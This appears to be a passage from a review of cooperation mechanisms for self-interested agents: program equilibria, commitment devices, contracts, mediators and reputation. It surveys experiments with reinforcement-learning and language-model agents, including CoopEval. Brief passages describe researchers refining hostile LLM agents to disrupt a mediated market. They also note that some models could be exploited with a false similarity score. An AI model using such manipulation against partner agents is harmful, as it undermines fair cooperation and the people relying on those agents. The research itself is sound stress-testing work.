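Players can also make conditional promises without a mediator to act for them, but each promise may then depend on the other. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to doing whatever the other does, their commitments allow them either to both cooperate or to both defect. If one player commits to matching the second player's move, and the second commits to doing the opposite of the first, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

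Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided this by having players submit computer programs that choose their moves for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Both players can therefore submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so the two programs form an equilibrium, even though the game lasts only one round. The program compares only the text of the two files, so it can't get stuck in a loop trying to work out what the other program will do. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits the basic idea to a 1988 paper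 by Howard.

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, similar to economists' "folk theorems" for repeated games. For each player, there is a lowest payoff that the others can force on it, even if it responds as well as it can. In the running game this is 1, because a player can always defect. Programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least this minimum, provided the players can reach it by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary. Everyone submits the same program, which contains the agreed moves and a punishment for each player. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs carry out the punishment meant for that player.

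These outcomes need not be fair. For example, the agreed program could have Column always cooperate and Row cooperate only 60 per cent of the time, giving Row an average of 2.4 and Column 1.2. This is an equilibrium because Column would get at most 1 if it submitted anything else. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Being able to read each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players choose.

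Checking for an exact copy is also a fragile way to recognise a cooperative partner. If two companies write programs that behave identically but differ by a single blank line, the programs defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers this kind of equilibrium unlikely in practice and proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it runs its partner's program to see how the partner would act against it, and copies that action.

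The small chance of cooperating outright prevents an endless loop. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain with a decision to cooperate, so the chain lasts about 20 steps on average. Each program in the chain then copies that decision, and both players cooperate. A partner that always defects gets 3 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.1, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

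Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that choose how to act by simulating their opponents. These programs respond in the same way to any two partners that behave identically, so companies don't have to agree on the exact text of a program. Cooper and colleagues suggest that these models could apply to AI agents. Simulating a large neural network may be more practical than reading its file, which reveals little about how the network will behave. But the agent's owner would still have to prove that the program it showed its partner is the one that will play.

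### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to any device that can choose a player's move. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire either a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible and otherwise defects. The lawyers know each other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the same reason that delegating to the mediator is, but nobody has to act for both sides.

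The devices are voluntary. Either spouse can appear without a lawyer, and the other side's lawyer then can't know in advance whether that spouse will cooperate.

To avoid circular promises, Kalai and colleagues require a device to respond to the device its opponent has chosen rather than the move that device makes. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If each shop instead posts a price of $500 and promises to charge $50 less than its competitor's *posted* price, both charge $450.

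Kalai and colleagues then prove that for any two-player game, there is a set of voluntary devices that can support every outcome in which both players get at least their guaranteed minimum. This covers some outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't, because the players can coordinate their random choices. For example, suppose that two players can each fight or give way:

| | Column fights | Column gives way |
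|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who gives way, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently sometimes both fight or both give way. If both fight with the same probability, they can average at most 3.125 each, by fighting 62.5 per cent of the time.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same paper, describes a coin toss that neither player can rig. Each player's device names the agreed plan and a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Row might fight if the result is below 0.5, and Column if it is above. As long as one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other player does. If the devices name different plans, each falls back on the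 move that holds its opponent to the minimum.

The draft also shows how players can convey information through their choice of device. In its example, a prize lies in one of three places, and two players each earn 1 if both go there. Each starts at a different place and knows only whether the prize is there. Without communication, they can find it together at most two thirds of the time. With devices, each player can choose a "stubborn" one, which stays put, or a "flexible" one, which goes to the partner's place if the partner's device is stubborn and to the third place if it is also flexible. If players choose the stubborn device only when the prize is where they start, they always find it together.

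Commitment devices could achieve these results, but they may be difficult to use. Players must choose matching devices, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that without substantial coordination, their construction gives players only the minimum. A contract makes matching easier because both players sign the same document. Players must also be able to see each other's devices. The draft cites a 1985 argument that hiring an agent changes nothing if the other side can't observe it, although later work found exceptions.

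*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theory to players with private information. It also repeats Oesterheld's objection to exact copies, that a device which checks its partner's identity can't reliably cooperate with a different device that would have made the same decisions. The paper avoids this problem by using computer programs, building on Oesterheld's approach.

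### Contracts in games played over time

A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to specify one fine. But in a game like Cleanup, agents make hundreds of moves, and whether a move helps depends on the state of the river. Christoffersen and colleagues designed a kind of contract for such games, an approach they call "formal contracting".

Before the game begins, one agent proposes a contract. It specifies how much reward each agent gives up or receives for every combination of game state and agents' actions, and it may also include a transfer on signing. The transfers always add up to zero. If any agent vetoes the contract, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, they play the same game with the transfers added to their rewards.

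In Cleanup, for example, an agent could offer to pay the others a fixed amount for each polluted square they clean. The agent making the offer benefits if the extra apples are worth more than the payments. The others benefit too, since without the contract nobody cleans and no apples grow. Agents that sign can still act as they like, but the payments change which actions are in their own interest.

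This differs from earlier contracts, which bound agents to particular actions without rewarding them. An agent would sign such a contract only if the agreed actions themselves left it better off, so none would agree to clean the river while others picked the apples. The designer would also have to program the individual moves involved in cleaning the river, whereas agents rewarded for cleaning can learn them on their own.

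Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning it produces the highest possible total payoff. The basic argument is easiest to follow in the running game, with Row proposing the contract.

The players can earn at most 4 between them, and Column can get 1 by vetoing the contract and defecting. Column therefore vetoes any contract that would leave it with less than 1, so Row can't get more than 3. Row can get 3 by proposing a contract that heavily fines defection and requires Column to pay Row 1 on signing. Both players then cooperate, so Column ends up with 2 − 1 = 1 and Row with 2 + 1 = 3. A contract that leads to less cooperation leaves less than 4 to divide, so Row would get less than 3 after Column gets the 1 it needs to sign. Row therefore proposes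 a contract that produces full cooperation, and keeps the entire gain.

In any equilibrium, Column accepts the original offer, even though it gets 1 whether it accepts or vetoes. If it vetoed, Row could ask for slightly less on signing, say 0.99, and Column would accept because it would gain 0.01. But Row would do better by asking for 0.999, and better still by asking for 0.9999, so it would have no best proposal. This can't be an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium every player must be making a best choice.

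The proof for longer games follows the same steps. The contract sets out the actions that would maximise the group's total reward in each state. It fines any agent that does something else, and the fine equals the most that agent could earn in the entire game. If an agent can earn at most R_max per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ, the fine is R_max/(1 − γ). With a maximum of one apple per step and γ = 0.99, the fine is 100 apples.

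This proof assumes that an agent accepts any contract that would benefit it. But in the formal model, all the agents, including the proposer, accept or reject simultaneously, so if Row and Column both plan to reject every contract, neither can change the outcome by accepting. This is the equilibrium with universal defection that Tewolde and colleagues describe. The theorem excludes it only if agents vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome. That assumption seems reasonable, since an agent loses nothing by accepting a contract that would benefit it. However, agents that learn by trial and error might take a long time to discover this if their partners reject every contract.

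### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a very large set of possible contracts, with a separate payment for every combination of state and actions. Christoffersen and colleagues used much simpler contracts in their experiments, each designed by hand for a particular game and with one adjustable number. A limited set may not contain a contract that works. In the running game, for example, a cap of 0.8 on fines would rule out every fine large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

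The proof also covers only games in which every agent can see the full state. The Cleanup agents that Hughes and colleagues trained saw only part of the grid, so it doesn't apply to them. Whoever enforces the contract also has to know which agent broke the rules. If the river is dirty because one of three agents stopped cleaning, a measurement of the pollution doesn't show which one to fine. The contract can be based on changes in the state alone, without reference to the agents' actions, if each agent's deviation would lead to a recognisably different state.

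Only one agent may propose contracts. The result still holds if that agent can propose new ones during the game, but it can fail if the right to propose moves between agents. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' moves determine who proposes next. In one equilibrium, the players sign a contract under which one cooperates and the other defects. With the payoffs from the running example, they earn a total of 3 a round instead of 4. The researchers explain that an agent can use a contract to strengthen its position in later bargaining, even if this reduces the total.

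Finally, this setup assumes perfect enforcement, because the contract changes the agents' rewards directly and they have no way to break it. In most real settings, somebody would have to detect defection and collect the fine. If the enforcer succeeds only some of the time, agents will compare the gain from defecting with the average fine. With a fine of 1.5, the enforcer would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to keep the average above 1. A larger fine could make up for weaker enforcement if the agents could afford to pay it.

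### When commitment is costly and players can leave

The arguments above mostly assume that committing is free and that players can't leave the game afterwards. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) drops both assumptions in an evolutionary model.

Adding 1 to every payoff in this game gives the running Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, exit. If either player exits, both get a fixed payoff between 1 and 2, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Before playing, each player decides whether to accept a joint commitment. If both accept, both give up some of their payoff. The commitment isn't binding, so they can still cooperate, defect or exit.

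A strategy specifies whether to accept the commitment, which of three actions to take if it forms and which to take if it doesn't. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. Song and Han simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy others with higher payoffs, and calculated how often each strategy would appear in the long run.

The option to exit made players slightly more willing to commit, except when the payoff for exiting was so high that the game was hardly worth playing. But it didn't make them cooperate. Even a small cost of commitment reduced cooperation to nearly zero, and most players exited. One would expect this, because a commitment with no enforcement is little more than cheap talk.

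Song and Han then added an institution that rewarded players for keeping their commitment. Under a strict rule, it rewarded only players who committed and then cooperated. Under a flexible rule, it also rewarded players who committed and then exited.

If a committed partner stays in the game, a player's payoff is 1 lower from cooperating than from defecting, so a reward above 1 would always make cooperation the better response. In the simulations, when the payoff for exiting was only slightly higher than for mutual defection, a reward of about 0.75 was enough for the strict rule to produce widespread cooperation. The most successful players cooperated when a commitment had formed and otherwise defected or exited. Raising the exit payoff reduced the number of players who committed and then defected.

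The flexible rule also increased cooperation, but some players accepted the commitment, collected the reward and left without playing. This became more common as the payoff for leaving rose, and these players displaced others who would have cooperated with a committed partner. Cooperation was therefore generally higher under the strict rule.

The flexible rule could still leave the population better off. Song and Han left the rewards out of their measure of welfare, since whatever the players gained from them, the institution lost. If exit gives each player 1.9, two players who leave each get only 0.1 less than they would from mutual cooperation, while two who defect each get 1 less. When the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule produced higher welfare over a wide range of exit payoffs. This is probably because such a small reward couldn't secure enough cooperation under the strict rule,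 so encouraging players to leave was better than having them defect.

The comparison also depends on the cost of commitment. When Song and Han raised this cost from 0.1 to 0.2, the strict rule produced higher welfare across more of the range. When the cost was very high, a large enough reward still led most players to commit and cooperate, but the cost could leave the population worse off than if everyone had defected without committing.

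## How four cooperation mechanisms perform with language-model agents

Contracts, mediators and repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, but the players still have to notice this and act on it. *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether language models do. It gives the same models the same games and changes only the mechanism. The researchers believe it is the first comparison of its kind. Earlier experiments usually studied one mechanism with agents built for it. A program written to play tit-for-tat, for example, cannot sign a contract. Language models can be tested with every mechanism because they can read the rules of each in plain English.

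### Six models and four dilemmas

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each to maximise its own total points. They labelled the actions with neutral codes and left out the games' names to keep the models from recalling a textbook strategy.

Two of the four dilemmas are the running Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a player who expects the other to name 5 can earn 6 by naming 4. A player who expects 4 does better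 with 3, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.

In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns, without seeing each other's choices. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. The second player does better by keeping the returns whatever the first does, so a first player who works this out doesn't invest, and both get 4.

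Every combination of models played each game three times, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners changed every round. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

Without any mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. In earlier studies, reasoning models defected and most ordinary models cooperated, but here Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning, both ordinary models, defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases in the public goods game.

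Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, reran the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Defecting is the correct choice for a model told to maximise its own points, so these results don't show what the models would do if a user asked for something else.

### How the agents set up each mechanism

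Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players got new partners every round. In the simple version, they saw their new partner's recent games. In the fuller version, they also saw what that partner's former partners had done before they met, what those players' partners had done, and so on.

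Tewolde and colleagues had the agents design the contracts and mediators. Each agent first proposed a contract that assigned a whole number to every possible action. A player who took an action would receive that many points from the others, or give them points if the number was negative. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and took effect only if every player signed it.

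In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent could propose 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, the smallest whole-number fine that works.

Agents also chose a mediator by making proposals and voting on them. Each proposal stated which action the mediator would take if one player delegated, if two did, and so on. After the vote, each agent could delegate to the winning mediator or choose its own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates is useless, because the other player can decline to delegate, defect and earn 3.

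The researchers held a vote because showing players all the proposals at once would have created a new coordination problem. Two players might each sign a different but equally good contract.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem mentioned earlier for contracts and mediators shows that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't imply that agents will cooperate.

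The proof for reputation requires the fuller record. Each player starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to cooperate when all its partners were in good standing. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. To apply this rule, a player has to know whether a new partner's past defection was cheating or justified punishment, which depends on the records of that partner's former partners. With either the simple record or the three-round histories from their experiments, the researchers could prove only the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

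Three rounds of punishment are enough to deter a selfish player if the others carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in each of the next three rounds that take place. With a 0.8 chance of each further round, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95.

### Results by game

The models' results differed greatly between the four mechanisms. The table gives normalised welfare, with each game's figure calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

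| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

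Nearly all of contracts' lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation averages 0.77. With three players, a single player that refuses to delegate can block a good mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. At least one of these two models was in 70 per cent of the three-player groups and 56 per cent of the two-player groups. Contracts also need every player to sign, but the models signed more reliably than they delegated.

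Repetition did best in the Trust Game, where the incentive to cooperate was weakest. A second player that keeps the returns gains 10 and can expect to lose about 11.7 over the next three rounds. Repetition achieved much less in the Traveler's Dilemma, even though a player that undercuts gains only 1 and loses about 5.9. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut their partners or free-rode in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, before they had any reason to retaliate.

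The models also shared the gains from contracts unevenly, which the averages don't show. Across the four games, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 and Claude scored 0.56. A player can score above 1 only if another player gets less than it would under full cooperation, since no outcome of these games produces a larger total. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 units, less than the 1 unit it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected.

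### Selection among the models

These averages assume that all six models are equally common, but users might move to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with the replicator dynamics introduced earlier. At each step, they multiplied every model's share of the population by

e^(0.1 × average payoff against the current population)

and then rescaled the shares so that they added up to 1. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors always earn 1 more, each step multiplies the ratio of defectors to cooperators by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Starting from equal numbers, defectors outnumber cooperators by two to one after seven steps and by about 22,000 to one after a hundred.

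A mediator that cooperates only when both players delegate makes selection favour the delegators instead, as in the earlier calculation. The simulations with the six language models followed the same pattern. After 1,000 steps without a mechanism, welfare had fallen from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. Welfare rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation. There are no comparable figures for reputation, because players kept changing partners and the researchers couldn't calculate payoffs for fixed match-ups.

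Welfare rose in these simulations because the models that used a mechanism badly became rare, not because any model changed its behaviour. In the public goods game with repetition, for example, the final population averaged 1.497 units out of a possible 1.5, but GPT-5.2 would have earned only 1.29 in it. The result is more encouraging for a platform whose users can easily switch models than for one whose users stay with a weak model because it is cheap.

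Selection also removed models that had done well by exploiting others. Qwen initially earned more than any other model in the public goods game with contracts, averaging 1.78. Against the final population it earned 1.47, slightly less than the average. But all six candidates were general-purpose models, and none had been trained to exploit a particular mechanism.

### Whether contracts are easier to reason about

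The theorem covers all four mechanisms, so it can't explain why some worked much better than others. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms may differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, the agent's final decision is only whether to delegate. Reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, predict what a stranger will do and decide how to respond.

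The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that their difficulty with reputation was in predicting other players rather than in understanding the mechanism. GPT-5.2 read the reasoning and marked which of 15 kinds of justification each decision contained. Under reputation, 58 per cent of decisions mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended, far more than under any other mechanism. GPT-5.2 almost never found a model confused about the rules. The models also responded to reputations oddly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

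Tewolde also cites the fuller record's poor performance as a sign that extra information can become clutter, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the gap between the two versions comes from the Trust Game. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers shortened the record from three rounds to two. Welfare rose from 0.41 to 0.49 with simple reputation and from 0.36 to 0.54 with fuller reputation, putting the fuller version slightly ahead. Lengthening the record to four rounds did not lower welfare with either version.

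The models' success at writing contracts varied by game. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81 per cent did. But in the Trust Game, every model except Claude succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time in writing a contract that could sustain cooperation. Mediators were hardest to design for the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, where the share of workable proposals was about 22 percentage points lower than the 80 to 89 per cent in the other two games.

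The vote made up for many of these failures. If two players each independently write a workable contract 60 per cent of the time, at least one succeeds 84 per cent of the time. In most games, all the players approved at least one proposal in common 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and they then signed the winning contract even more often. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. Each mechanism also had its weakest results or lost its lead in that game, so agents' ability to agree on a good design seems to matter as much as their ability to follow one.

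Tewolde and colleagues also ran the mechanisms on a Stag Hunt, in which successful coordination earned each player 5. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve it for the two weakest models.

| Average payoff in the Stag Hunt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contracts | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediation | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Repetition | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Simple reputation | 5.00 | 4.93 |
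| Fuller reputation | 4.83 | 5.00 |

Based on this, the researchers warn that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Reputation, which did worst in the dilemmas, did best in the stag hunt. A hunter only needs to see that its partner usually hunts stag, whereas a player in a dilemma must also consider how strangers will treat it later if it defects now. The models could evidently read a record of past play, but they had more trouble acting on it when they could gain by defecting.

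The ranking may reflect how much each mechanism depends on trust between players, rather than how easy it is to understand. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, a good mediator comes close to this, since delegating is never worse than the alternatives. Repetition and reputation make cooperation worthwhile only if other players are likely to return it. Trust doesn't explain every result either, since mediation did slightly better than contracts in the Trust Game, where no mediator can make delegating a dominant choice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present the same incentives in clearer and more confusing ways.

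Some failures had mainly other causes. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as its best move, but it then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the other models' explanations, the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the logic of equilibrium, which fits the theory's assumption of self-interest.

### Cheap talk and other omissions

Tewolde and colleagues deliberately left out cheap talk. Their appendix groups it with two other arrangements that don't count as cooperation mechanisms. In one, a player commits to a strategy before the others choose, and in the other, a third party recommends a move to each player. Defecting remains the dominant choice in a one-shot dilemma under all three.

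This is a reasonable rule for selfish players, but it means that *CoopEval* has no figures for messages, alone or combined with a contract. Its agents also could not discuss their proposals before voting. Messages raised cooperation in the repeated games that Lorè and colleagues studied, so adding them might have changed *CoopEval*'s results for repetition.

The ranking is based on one or two versions of each mechanism, and Tewolde acknowledges that other versions could change it. Contracts and mediation may have done well partly because of the voting procedure, while reputation may have done poorly because the agents had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. Three repeats per match-up are too few to support firm conclusions about any particular pair of models. For instance, Claude's average of 0.85 with contracts in the public goods game has a reported margin of 0.62 either way,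 which is more than the difference between universal defection and universal cooperation.

In these experiments, signed contracts always paid out and mediators always followed their plans, so the scores for both mechanisms reflect perfect enforcement. Developers have since released stronger models, which might design better contracts but might also find ways to exploit weaker partners.

Finally, none of the agents had been trained specifically to cooperate or reciprocate. Tewolde and colleagues argue that training for kindness may not survive competition, but they base this on earlier research, not their own comparison. *CoopEval* can't show whether agents trained like those of Piche and colleagues would have cooperated as well through repetition alone, or better with a contract.

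### Later experiments with more mechanisms

Kundu and colleagues extended the comparison to a mechanism that changes only what agents know. They gave each player a score for how similar its decisions were to its partner's. Suppose Row believes Column will make the same choice as Row with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns Row 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so Row cooperates if *b* is above one half. Many game theorists would reject this reasoning and say Row should still defect, because Row's choice doesn't cause Column's.

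Six of the nine models nevertheless went from always defecting to full cooperation as the score rose, which they reached at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and went back to defecting above that.

The researchers then obtained real scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests, or by asking the models to judge how similar they were. When models judged each other, normalised welfare ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the test and on what they saw of each other's answers. When the score was how often two models agreed on very hard exam questions, they hardly cooperated.

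Kundu and colleagues rank the self-judged scores somewhere between fourth among the mechanisms and level with contracts. However, they seem to have compared results from the Prisoner's Dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. Compared with *CoopEval*'s results for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the scores perform somewhere between about as well as simple reputation and slightly better than repetition, but worse than both mediation and contracts. Gemini and Claude also cooperated in response to a similarity score even when the prompt explained that it came from random coin tosses, so a dishonest agent could probably exploit them with a false score.

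*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares messaging alone with seven added mechanisms, including contracts, mediation, reputation and fines, in a market of 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. The agents could always message each other, and each could produce only one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3, so the agent had to trade. But an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Over 200 rounds, the researchers gradually introduced up to 16 hostile agents.

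Mediation outperformed contracts here. This may be partly because every trade involved only two parties, so an agent that refused to delegate held up only its own trades. Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with hostile language-model agents, whose prompts they improved over six versions. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent, but the market kept working. This test was harder than any in *CoopEval*, although it covered only one model and one mechanism.

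Contracts can also be much more flexible than a list of numbers. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of models cross a board of coloured tiles. Entering a tile used up a chip of its colour, and one player held the red chips while the other held the blue. Before moving, the players could negotiate over which tiles each would supply chips for on the other's behalf. In one version, a separate language model turned their agreement into a list that the game enforced. In another, that model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

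Wyse and colleagues report that these contracts can produce better cooperation than ordinary trading. They tested each model only with a copy of itself, so no pair combined stronger and weaker models, a mix that caused problems in *CoopEval*. In the second version, enforcement also depends on another language model's reading of a conversation, so a player could lose a payment it was owed if that model misread the agreement.

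## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

*CoopEval* tested the same agents under different mechanisms, while the training studies tested differently trained agents in the same game. A designer choosing between the two approaches needs an experiment that includes both, and three studies come close. One compares contracts with a central controller, another compares one-word messages with written lessons, and the third compares negotiated plans with contracts and a mediator.

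### Contracts against a central controller

Besides proving their theorem about formal contracts, Christoffersen and colleagues ran experiments with groups of two, four and eight reinforcement-learning agents in five games. They trained every group in five ways:

- Separate training, in which each agent learns from its own reward alone.
- Joint training, in which a single controller chooses every agent's action and learns from the total reward.
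- Gifting, in which each agent learns from its own reward but can hand some of it to another agent at any step.
- Plain contracting, in which a standard learning algorithm trains the agents' proposals, votes and play all at once.
- MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), which uses the same contracts but trains the agents in two phases.

The two phases address a problem in plain contracting. If an agent in Cleanup offers a generous payment for cleaning before the others have learned how to clean, the offer has no effect. The agent learns that the offer is useless and stops making it, so the others never get to practise under it.

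In the first phase, which takes up nine-tenths of training, MOCA imposes randomly drawn contracts, regardless of whether the agents want them. The agents know which contract applies and learn to maximize their earnings under it, including contract payments. They also learn to estimate what each contract is worth to them. In the second phase, MOCA freezes the way they play and trains only their proposals and votes.

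Unanimous votes are rare early in training when the group is large. If seven agents each accept a proposal with probability one half, the chance that all seven accept is 1 in 128. MOCA picks two of the voters at random and counts only their votes, which raises the chance to 1 in 4. This speeds up learning, but it departs from the theorem's rule that any agent can veto a contract.

With two agents, the Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments is the running example. In a group of *n*, everyone gets *n* if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If some cooperate and others defect, each defector gets *n* + 1 and each cooperator gets nothing. In the public goods game, each agent can invest up to one unit, and the pot grows by 20 per cent before the group splits it. Harvest and Cleanup work as described earlier, except that the agents in Harvest can't fine each other, and they see a short list of facts,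 such as the position of the nearest apple, instead of a picture of the grid.

In the fifth game, Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars on the way to a merge. Each step of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and 1 for a car. Making room delays the cars, so they won't do it without compensation, but the ambulance gains so much that it can compensate them and still come out well ahead.

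Each contract had one number for the agents to settle.

| Game | What the contract charges or pays for | MOCA compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A fine for defecting, from 0 to *n* | At least as good |
| Public goods | A charge for each unit not invested, from 0 to 1.2 | Worse, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | A fine for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby, from 0 to 10 | At least as good with four or eight agents |
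| Cleanup | A payment for each piece of waste removed, from 0 to 0.2 | At least as good |
| Emergency Merge | A payment from the ambulance to cars that stay behind it, from 0 to 100 per unit of distance | About the same |

MOCA also earned more than separate training and gifting in every game except two-agent Harvest, where separate training did best. In Harvest and Cleanup, MOCA often beat joint training by a wide margin, while plain contracting fell behind as the groups grew. This is good evidence that contracts help agents that would otherwise learn to act selfishly.

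The wins over joint training are weaker evidence for contracts than they seem. A contract only moves reward between agents, so a central controller could make the agents act the same way and earn the same total reward. A perfectly trained controller could therefore never do worse, so when the controller lost, its training had failed to find a policy that was available to it.

Christoffersen and colleagues blame the number of combined actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the controller chooses among 4 combinations with two agents and 256 with eight. A controller that improves by small steps may also get stuck at an outcome where seven agents defect and exploit the one that cooperates. The eight agents then earn a total of 63, compared with 64 if they all cooperate, but switching any one defector to cooperation cuts the total to 54. The normalised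 welfare of this outcome is 0.98, even though one agent is being exploited.

Two-agent Harvest is the clearest case of failed optimisation. The grid is wide enough that two agents hardly get in each other's way, so there is almost no dilemma to solve. The controller could have copied the selfish agents, yet it earned less than they did. Contracts also did badly, although the agents could have set the fine to zero and played the original game.

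The researchers tested several network sizes for every method to give the controller a fair chance, and they ended up making its layers four times as wide as the individual agents'. Each result comes from five training runs.

MOCA's losses in the public goods game probably come from its random contracts. An agent that invests a unit gets back 1.2/*n* of it, so investing is worthwhile only if the charge for not investing exceeds 1 − 1.2/*n*. That threshold is 0.4 with two agents and 0.85 with eight. If MOCA draws charges evenly between 0 and 1.2, about 67 per cent of them are high enough for two agents but only 29 per cent for eight, so agents in the larger group spend most of their practice in games where investing isn't worthwhile. Plain contracting lets agents keep practising under a good contract once they find one, and joint training did not beat it. Christoffersen and colleagues give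 a similar explanation: the best behaviour in this game is trivial to carry out once an agent has a reason to do it.

The contracts had another advantage that had little to do with agreement: the researchers had written into them which actions matter. In Harvest, an agent pays the fine as soon as it picks an apple from a thin patch, and in Cleanup it gets paid as soon as the waste disappears. The central controller has to learn which actions matter from apples that grow, or don't grow, many steps later.

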